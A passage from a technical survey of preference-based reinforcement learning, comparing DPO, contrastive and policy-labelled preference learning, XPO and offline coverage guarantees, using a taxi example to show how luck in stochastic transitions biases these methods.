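Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return, minus penalties, that the learner can still collect from state $s$. The best policy then satisfies, at every step,

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s)$$

With deterministic transitions, the expected value of the next state is simply the value of the state that the learner reaches. When one adds up the steps of a trajectory, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last step is zero. This leaves

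$$\sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V^*(s_0)$$

Two trajectories from the same start share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels in a comparison just as $Z(x)$ did. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum on the left is the same quantity that one-step DPO uses, and the loss does not change. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every per-token reward has an equivalent in this form that predicts the same preferences and has the same best policy.

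Each token therefore has an implicit reward, although the judge compares only whole answers. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards identified the altered words, but a single example does not show how often this works.

They also searched for answers with a high implicit reward by keeping several promising continuations at each token. With five continuations, summaries won 10–15% more often against the human-preferred summary than without the search. With more than five, the answers became very long and won less often. Bakshi and Bose's robots also did worse when their planners searched too hard for a high learned reward.

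DPO can also make preferred answers less likely. This follows from its loss, which depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both probabilities can fall while the gap widens. The log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy must be negative on average over the reference policy's own answers whenever the two policies differ. When developers first train the reference policy on the preferred answers, as they often do, the log-probability of those answers therefore falls on average.

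### Luck

If an action can have several results, the intermediate values no longer cancel. The sum becomes

$$\sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \left(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})] - V^*(s_{t+1})\right)$$

Each bracket is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state the learner reached, so it is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket. Only one wins, but their choices were equally good. The paper splits any return into the value of the starting state, the skill in the actions and the luck in the transitions. The log-ratios in DPO measure skill, but a passenger who compares finished trips judges the return, which includes luck.

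In the two-action example, the expected return after choosing "Risky" is 1.8. A trip through the open crossing returns 6, of which 4.2 is luck. A trip that waits for the goods train returns 0, so its luck is −1.8. Subtracting the luck leaves both trips worth 1.8, and their log-ratios are equal because the policy made the same choice in both.

DPO treats these equal log-ratios as if they were the returns. It therefore predicts a 50% chance that the passenger prefers a lucky risky trip to an unlucky one, although the passenger does so 99.8% of the time. No change to the policy can improve this prediction, so training on such comparisons does not change the policy.

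For comparisons of "Risky" with "Safe", DPO has a single number to fit:

$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{Risky})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Risky})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{Safe})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Safe})}$$

Every risky trip gets the same score, so DPO can match only the overall win rate of 42.4% for "Risky". As before, this rate corresponds to a lead of −0.30 instead of the correct +0.30.

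A weak penalty magnifies the mistake. If the reference policy takes each action half the time and β is 0.1, the correct policy takes "Risky" 95% of the time, but DPO's policy takes it only 5% of the time. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to −0.30.

One could try to subtract the luck from each trip. Pan and Schölkopf do this for numerical rewards by training a network to represent the transitions and requiring the luck to average zero. With comparisons, the learner would need a transition model and an estimate of $V^*$, both of which DPO was designed to avoid.

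Fitting a reward first also solves the problem, provided the reward can depend on the state the taxi reaches. The learner then converts preferences into differences in return before averaging over random outcomes, as the zeroth-order policy gradient does, and gets +0.30.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) keeps the simple loss but makes a different assumption about the judge. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the proposal of Knox and colleagues that people judge how far behaviour falls short of the best decisions. With stochastic transitions, the shortfall of an action is

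$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. It averages over everything that might happen next, so luck drops out. A passenger who judged in this way would prefer "Risky" to "Safe" 57% of the time, whether or not the crossing was open that morning.

CPL assumes that the best policy maximises the return plus a bonus of strength α for varying its actions. The log-probability of an action under that policy is then proportional to minus its shortfall:

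$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The learner can therefore score each stretch of behaviour by summing α log π(a|s) over its steps, discounting later ones, and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two scores. No terms have to cancel between steps, so the two stretches may start in different states and stop before the task is finished. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a reference policy, in which log-ratios replace the log-probabilities.

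CPL gets +0.30 when the passenger judges decisions but −0.30 when she judges outcomes, because it too gives every risky trip the same score. The improvement comes from the passenger, who must know how often the crossing is open and ignore what she has just seen.

It is uncertain whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they choose. But they collected their human judgements in a deterministic grid world, so they did not test whether people ignore luck. They also point out that the two kinds of judge behave identically when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. It therefore makes no difference which model of the judge is right when people compare complete answers to a prompt.

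Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A simulated judge compared 64-step segments by shortfall, as CPL assumes. The main alternative fitted a reward and then learned a policy from the same recordings. With 10,000 comparisons and compact observations, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With image observations, CPL and the alternative performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the alternative, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

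CPL had mixed results with human judgements. With 100 human comparisons on the one-legged Hopper, CPL scored 109 and the alternative 89. With 500 comparisons of older, more varied recordings of a walking robot, CPL scored 48 and the alternative 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the one person who labelled the walker comparisons followed a rule planned in advance and so did not judge shortfalls. These simulated robots are nearly deterministic, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of luck.

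### Poor driving or bad luck

CPL also assumes that the best policy takes over after each recorded action. Suppose a driver makes a good turn at the station and then gets lost. The passenger dislikes the trip, and the learner, which does not know who was driving, may blame the turn or bad luck. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, call this a likelihood mismatch. Their remedy is to label each trajectory with the policy that produced it. The score of an action becomes

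$$\alpha\left(\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - D(s,a)\right)$$

where $D(s,a)$ measures how far the recorded policy is expected to depart from the best one later on. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements on Meta-World with recordings from several policies. The labels separate poor driving from bad luck, but they do not remove luck from the judgement. In the two-action example the taxi has nothing left to decide after the junction, so $D$ is zero and a passenger who judges outcomes still produces −0.30.

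*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text. Appending a token is deterministic, but how an answer continues still matters if the judge compares unfinished reasoning. A half-written proof has earned no reward yet, so the judge has to imagine whether the writer will complete it. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference data.

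The judge can instead compare single actions taken in the same state. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) presents the Dual-Feedback Actor, which assumes that the odds of preferring one action to another depend on the ratio of their probabilities under the policy. The paper proves that this recovers the policy that maximises return plus a bonus for varied actions, even with stochastic transitions. The theorem requires the judge's preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model with $Q^*$ in place of the return, so the judge again has to average over chance outcomes.

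Khorasani and colleagues tested the method on a grid with randomly reversed moves, like Zhang and Ying's. It did better than a learned reward with PPO, online DPO and the zeroth-order policy gradient, and came close to PPO with the true reward. But here 500 simulated judges voted on whole trajectories based on return, which the theorem does not cover. The method probably succeeded because a reversed move can help as easily as it can hurt, so the policy with the higher average return also tends to win more often. A grid with rare, large rewards would be a harder test. Khorasani and colleagues also had to write their own implementation of the zeroth-order policy gradient, the method that had performed best in Zhang and Ying's experiment.

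The table shows what lead each method would estimate for "Risky" over "Safe" from unlimited comparisons of finished trips. The true lead is +0.30.

| Method | Passenger judges outcomes | Passenger judges decisions | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, then planning | +0.30 | +0.30 | A transition model, given or estimated |
| DPO | −0.30 | +0.30 | A reference policy |
| Contrastive preference learning | −0.30 | +0.30 | A known discount factor |
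| Policy-labelled preference learning | −0.30 | +0.30 | The policy behind each trip |
| Dual-Feedback Actor | −0.30 | +0.30 | Nothing further |

The learned reward gives the right answer in both columns. If the passenger judges decisions, the learner wrongly treats the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. Hejna and colleagues proved that the optimal advantage, if exact, has the same best policy as the true reward.

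### Reward learning or direct optimisation

When transitions are deterministic, both routes aim at the same policy, and the choice depends on data and computation. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared them on one-step problems. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, that $d_P$ features determine the policy's log-probabilities, and that each method finds the exact optimum of its objective. After $n$ comparisons, the shortfalls from the best penalised policy are of the order of

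$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \quad \text{for reward learning}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \quad \text{for DPO}$$

Suppose the reward has 10 features, the policy has 100 and β is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the error bounds with 10,000 comparisons are 0.03 for reward learning and 0.1 for DPO. With a million comparisons, DPO has the smaller bound, at 0.001 against 0.003 for reward learning.

DPO's advantage with large datasets is smaller than it looks. The penalty keeps both policies away from the best unpenalised one, and the resulting shortfall does not shrink with more data while β stays at 0.1. In this analysis, reward learning can set β to zero, but DPO cannot because its own term would become infinite. The best β for DPO is of the order of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of the same order. The two rates then differ only in the number of features.

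DPO has an advantage over reward learning when no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. Reward learning then has a constant error that more comparisons cannot remove, while DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as the data grow, provided its policy class is rich enough.

In longer tasks the reward is often much simpler than the policy. If a taxi only has to arrive quickly, its reward is a single number, −1 per turn, but its policy must specify a turn at each of 20 junctions. Nika and colleagues therefore expect the difference in features to matter more in these tasks. Their own extension of DPO to many steps compares how often policies visit each state and action, and it too requires deterministic transitions.

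These bounds assume that we can find the best policy for a learned reward, which is often the hardest part of the work. They therefore don't account for DPO's main practical advantage, which is that it skips this step.

### Exploring with the same formula

DPO can also collect new comparisons as it learns, by drawing two answers from its current policy and asking which is better. This can fail badly when the reference policy rarely takes the best action. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that, with just two actions and a β of 0.01, online DPO may still be far from the best policy after more than 130,000 rounds. Their algorithm, XPO, adds a reason to explore:

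1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, for the same prompt.
2. Ask which is better and store the comparison.
3. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss plus $\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde\tau_i)$, where the $\tilde\tau_i$ are the reference policy's answers so far and α now sets the strength of exploration.

The extra term favours policies that make the reference policy's answers less likely, which leaves more probability for untried ones. A more exact justification is that, for the best policy, β times the log-ratio of a trajectory equals $R(\tau) - V^*(s_0)$. If the return of an answer is fixed, a lower log-ratio implies a higher starting value. The term therefore favours optimistic estimates of that value, and the learner keeps exploring until comparisons contradict them.

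The argument needs the equation to hold for every trajectory, so XPO requires deterministic transitions. The learner need not know the transitions, because the loss contains only the probabilities of actions. An unfamiliar building with a fixed layout would qualify. The starting state may be random. If it is known before a taxi departs whether the crossing is open, that information is part of the starting state, and XPO applies as long as the passenger compares trips that began under the same conditions. XPO does not apply if this is discovered only at the crossing. Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO objective is unsuitable for stochastic transitions without further changes.

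After $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the best penalised policy is at most of the order of

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $V_{\max}$ bounds the scaled log-ratios, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered, and $C$ measures how hard it is for any one dataset to cover them all. Unlike online DPO, XPO does not need exponentially more comparisons as β shrinks. It still needs many more when judgements are near-certain, since the exponential factor is about 7 when returns range up to 1 and about 163,000 when they range up to 6. The loss in step 3 is also harder to minimise than the DPO loss, especially when β is small. In a preliminary experiment with language models, XPO matched DPO variants that do not explore deliberately, while using significantly fewer comparisons.

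Even for language models, the environment is no longer deterministic when the model does more than write a single answer. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training DPO on whole conversations and on the runs of models that browse the web. The transitions then include users' messages and the contents of web pages, which the model cannot predict with certainty. A model may ask a good question and get an unhelpful reply, and a judge who sees only how the conversation ended may reject the conversation as a result.

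## What must stored data contain when no new trajectories can be tried?

A learner that can try new trajectories can correct a mistaken belief about the harbour by driving there. If it has only stored data, the mistake stays in its policy.

The data must be enough to estimate both what the judge prefers and where actions lead. Only the first estimate needs judgements, so the two can come from different datasets. For example, a taxi company might have a million unlabelled trips in its logs and ask passengers to compare a few dozen pairs. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this with a simulated ball in a maze in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted a reward to about 15 comparisons, used it to label a million recorded steps, and passed the result to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from stored data alone. As with online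 learning, neither kind of data can make up for gaps in the other.

### Four kinds of coverage

Let μ be the policy that produced the stored data, and let $q_\pi(h,s,a)$ be the probability that policy π is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. One can measure coverage by steps or by whole trajectories:

$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{q_\pi(h,s,a)}{q_\mu(h,s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_\tau \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}$$

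The lowest possible value is 1, and lower is better. A value of 20 means π does something 20 times as often as the recorded drivers did, and an infinite value means it does something they never did. Some guarantees require good coverage of only one policy, usually the best. Others require it for every policy the optimiser might choose, so the highest value among them counts.

Suppose a trip passes through several junctions, each with two turns, and the recorded drivers take the better turn 80% of the time, independently at each junction. The best policy always takes the better turn, and the policy the data covers least always takes the worse one.

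| What is compared | Best policy | Worst-covered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, for any length of trip | 1.25 | 5 |
| Whole trips of 10 turns | 9.3 | 9.8 million |
| Whole trips of 30 turns | 808 | 9 × 10²⁰ |

In 1,000 recorded trips of 30 turns each, the better turn appears about 800 times at every junction, but only about one trip takes the better turn at all 30. Step coverage can never be worse than trajectory coverage, because the probability of a step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it.

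### The best guaranteed value

A learner that simply maximises a fitted reward needs data that cover all policies well. Otherwise, it may choose a poorly covered policy whose value it has overestimated, because the data are too sparse to reveal the error. A pessimistic learner avoids this by computing each policy's lowest value under all the reward and transition models that fit the data reasonably well, then choosing the policy whose lowest value is highest.

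In the two-action example, suppose the learner knows the returns and has records of 100 trips, with the crossing open on 30 of them. Within two standard errors, the probability that it is open lies between 0.21 and 0.39, so "Risky" is worth between 1.25 and 2.35, with a best estimate of 1.8. A pessimistic learner compares the lower bound of 1.25 with the 1.5 that "Safe" guarantees, and chooses "Safe". This lowers its expected return by 0.3 per trip. If the records instead covered 1,000 trips, with the crossing open on 300, the lower bound for "Risky" would rise to 1.63 and the pessimistic learner would choose it.

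Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this principle to comparisons. Their learner proceeds as follows:

1. Find the reward function that makes the judgements most probable, and keep every other reward function that explains them almost as well.
2. Do the same for the transition models, using the recorded steps from both trajectories in each pair.
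3. Choose the policy
$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r,P} \left\{ J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \right\}$$

Here $J(\pi; r, P)$ is the value of $\pi$ under reward $r$ and transition model $P$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, such as the recorded ones. Comparisons reveal only differences in return, so lowering every trajectory's return by the same amount fits the data equally well. Subtracting the expected return under $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ removes this ambiguity, and the guarantee becomes a lower bound on how much $\pi$ improves on the recorded behaviour.

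With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall from any target policy is at most of the order of

$$\kappa\, C_r \sqrt{\frac{\log M_r}{N}} + H r_{\max} C_P \sqrt{\frac{\log M_P}{N}}$$

where $M_r$ and $M_P$ count the functions needed to approximate the two model classes, $r_{\max}$ is the largest return, and κ is the largest reciprocal slope of the preference curve, as before. $C_P$ measures coverage for the transitions, and good step coverage is enough to keep it small. $C_r$ measures how much larger the reward error can be for the target policy than for the recorded pairs. It can be as large as the square root of $C_{\text{traj}}$, but may be much smaller when a few features determine the reward.

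If the transitions are known and the target is the reference itself, the bound is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour. Improving on that behaviour can take many comparisons. With three features, returns that differ by up to 6, $C_r = 1$ and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, the first term requires about 49 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

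The reward may depend on the whole trajectory, and the policy on the whole history. Step 3 is hard to compute in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward to make that policy score worse, with a penalty for rewards that fit the judgements badly.

### Drivers with a memory

Zhan and colleagues also proved that good step coverage is not always enough, even when the return is a sum over steps. In a taxi version of their counterexample, each trip has two junctions. Half the recorded drivers turn left then right, and the other half turn right then left. Each turn appears in half the trips at each junction, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2 for every policy that makes the same two turns on every trip.

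One possible reward gives 1 for each left turn, and another gives 1 for each right turn. Both give every recorded trip a return of 1, so no number of comparisons between these trips can distinguish the two rewards. The best policy turns left twice under the first reward and right twice under the second. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its shortfalls under the two rewards add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Checking trajectory coverage reveals the problem, because no recorded trip has two left turns or two right turns.

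This counterexample requires the second turn to depend on the first. If the drivers tossed a coin at each junction, a quarter of the trips would have two left turns, and comparisons could distinguish the rewards. Pooled data can have the same gap even if no driver's second turn depends on their first. One driver who always turns left and then right, and another who always does the reverse, would together produce this dataset.

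### When good step coverage is enough

A learned reward may have errors that cancel on the recorded trajectories but not on new ones. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that step coverage can still replace trajectory coverage if a single policy without memory produced the data.

Suppose the reward is too high by 1 on the northern approach to the station and correct on the southern approach. For every recorded trip to have the right total, the reward after the station would have to be too low by 1 on trips from the north and correct on trips from the south. But a driver without memory continues in the same way from either direction, so the same later steps follow both approaches, and their errors cannot depend on which approach was taken. Errors can therefore cancel only to a limited extent at states the drivers often visit. The average squared error in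 the return under a new policy is at most of the order of $H^3 C_{\text{step}}$ times that on the recorded trips.

Jia and colleagues first applied this result to trajectories with numerical scores. Their learner fits a reward to half the data, uses it to label every step of the other half, and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm. The reward is fixed before the algorithm chooses a policy, so the data must cover all policies well. They also describe a pessimistic version that requires coverage of only the best policy. When the data are comparisons instead, they fit the reward by maximum likelihood and prove a bound that also depends on step coverage. They prove a similar bound for DPO when transitions are deterministic.

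The result offers no such advantage for a language model that writes one token at a time, because the model's state contains all the earlier tokens. Covering the last step therefore means covering the whole answer.

### Scores and comparisons

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, combined step coverage with pessimism. Their June 2026 paper assumes that

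- one policy without memory produced all the trajectories independently;
- the return is a sum of hidden rewards between 0 and 1;
- the stored steps cover the best policy;
- the class of candidate rewards contains the true one;
- the class of value functions contains, at least approximately, the Bellman update of each of its members, for every policy and candidate reward.

The last condition is hard to satisfy. Enlarging the class does not necessarily help, because the class must then also contain the updates of the added functions.

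Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps:

1. Choose a reward and a value function together. They should fit the trajectory scores and nearly satisfy the Bellman equation, while giving the current policy as little advantage as possible over the recorded actions.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{f(s,a)/\eta}$, where $f$ is this pessimistic value function and η controls the size of the change.

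The final policy picks one of the policies from these rounds at random before each trajectory and follows it to the end. For comparisons, the algorithm uses the logistic loss instead of the squared error in the scores.

The table shows how many trajectories (or pairs of trajectories, for comparisons) are needed for a shortfall of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. $C$ is the step coverage of the best policy.

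| Feedback | Sufficient number | Proven minimum in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical score per trajectory | $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One comparison per pair | $(1+1/\alpha)\,H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ | No matching bound |

For scores, with $C = 2$ and a shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible return, this is about 20,000 trips of 10 steps or 180,000 trips of 30 steps, ignoring constants. The minimum applies even with deterministic transitions and two actions. It grows with $H$ and ε in the same way as the sufficient number, but the proof fixes $C$ at 2, so it does not show how the minimum depends on coverage.

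When the learner sees the reward of every step, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing many rewards into one score. Noise also matters, because each score in their hard case is either 0 or $H$ and matches the return only on average. If each score were the exact return, $H+1$ suitably varied trips would be enough to identify the better turn at every junction.

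The bound for comparisons looks similar because the abstract describes α as a constant. However, it depends on the length of the trip and on how decisive the judge is:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{2\,(1+e^{\beta H})^2}{\beta^2 e^{\beta H}}$$

For a judge with β = 1, this multiplies the required number by about 44,000 for 10 steps and 970 million for 20. A less decisive judge with β = 1/H reduces the factor to about $10H^2$, but the required number then grows with $H^6$. The theorem shows that comparisons can support the same kind of learning as scores, but it does not show that they need only a similar amount of data. Without a matching lower bound, it is also unknown how much of the extra data is necessary.

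### When only a flawless trip counts

Some goals require more than good step coverage. Suppose a trip scores 1 if every turn is right and 0 otherwise, and the recorded drivers toss a coin at each junction. Step coverage of the best policy is 2, the same as in the hard case for summed rewards, but Ren and Xie proved that the learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trips for $H$ junctions. In some environments with 30 junctions, the best policy always scores 1, but a policy learned from 268 million trips falls short of that by at least 1/8 in expectation. Almost every recorded trip scores 0, whether it has one wrong turn or 20. The same limit applies to comparisons, because a learner could generate them from the scores.

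For outcomes between sums and all-or-nothing, the difficulty depends on how much the outcome reveals about individual steps. To measure this, Ren and Xie take two candidate rewards, square their difference at each step, and add up the squares. They divide this total by the squared difference between the outcomes the two candidates predict, and use the largest such ratio. In the 30-junction example, changing which turn is correct at one junction changes the outcome of only two of the billion possible trips, so the ratio is at least 540 million. A second coefficient measures how much information about rewards the Bellman updates lose.

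A generalised OPAC needs only polynomially many trajectories if both coefficients are moderate and the rule that combines the rewards is known and suits backward calculation. But a large first coefficient does not prove that a task is hard. Even when the rewards are summed, this coefficient is infinite if the candidate rewards allow a constant to move from one step to another, because the total stays the same.

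### Benchmarks that do not need a reward

A pessimistic learner stays close to the recorded behaviour unless the data justify a change, so if that behaviour is good, the learner may do well whatever reward it receives. Shin and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline tasks. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and trained policies as usual. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs, for advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better results.

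| Task and recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Small maze, varied goals | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze, varied goals | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

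On five of the 14 locomotion, maze and traffic tasks, a constant reward did better than the true reward. With zero reward everywhere, the algorithm gives all recorded actions equal weight and simply imitates them. The reward mattered most when the recordings were random or served many different goals.

Shin and colleagues conclude that expert recordings often lead to expert performance without any reward information. The HalfCheetah result supports this only weakly, because even the true reward produced a much lower score from expert recordings than from medium-quality ones. The result does show that the task cannot be used to distinguish a good learned reward from a useless one.

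The same problem affects tests of preference learning. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, a reward learned from selected comparisons scored 94 on medium-quality Hopper data. The average reward would score 104, so the learned reward's score doesn't show that the comparisons helped. In the small maze, the learned reward also scored 94, but the average reward would score only 13, so the comparisons made a real difference there. Bakshi and Bose's cloned policy, which uses no reward, served as a similar control in their planning experiments.

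Shin and colleagues also designed tasks in which imitation is not enough. In one, the recorded ball moves between random points in an open maze, and the judge prefers anticlockwise orbits. No recording contains a complete orbit, but the learner joined recorded pieces into one. Another task used 1,000 random recordings of a cart and pole. The pole stayed balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 under the learned policy.

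Six people also taught the ball both the orbit and a goal in the medium maze. Each answered 100 questions about randomly chosen pairs, and the learner then selected the most informative answers. The best version scored 123 in the medium maze, compared with 135 with the true reward and at most 35 with a constant one.
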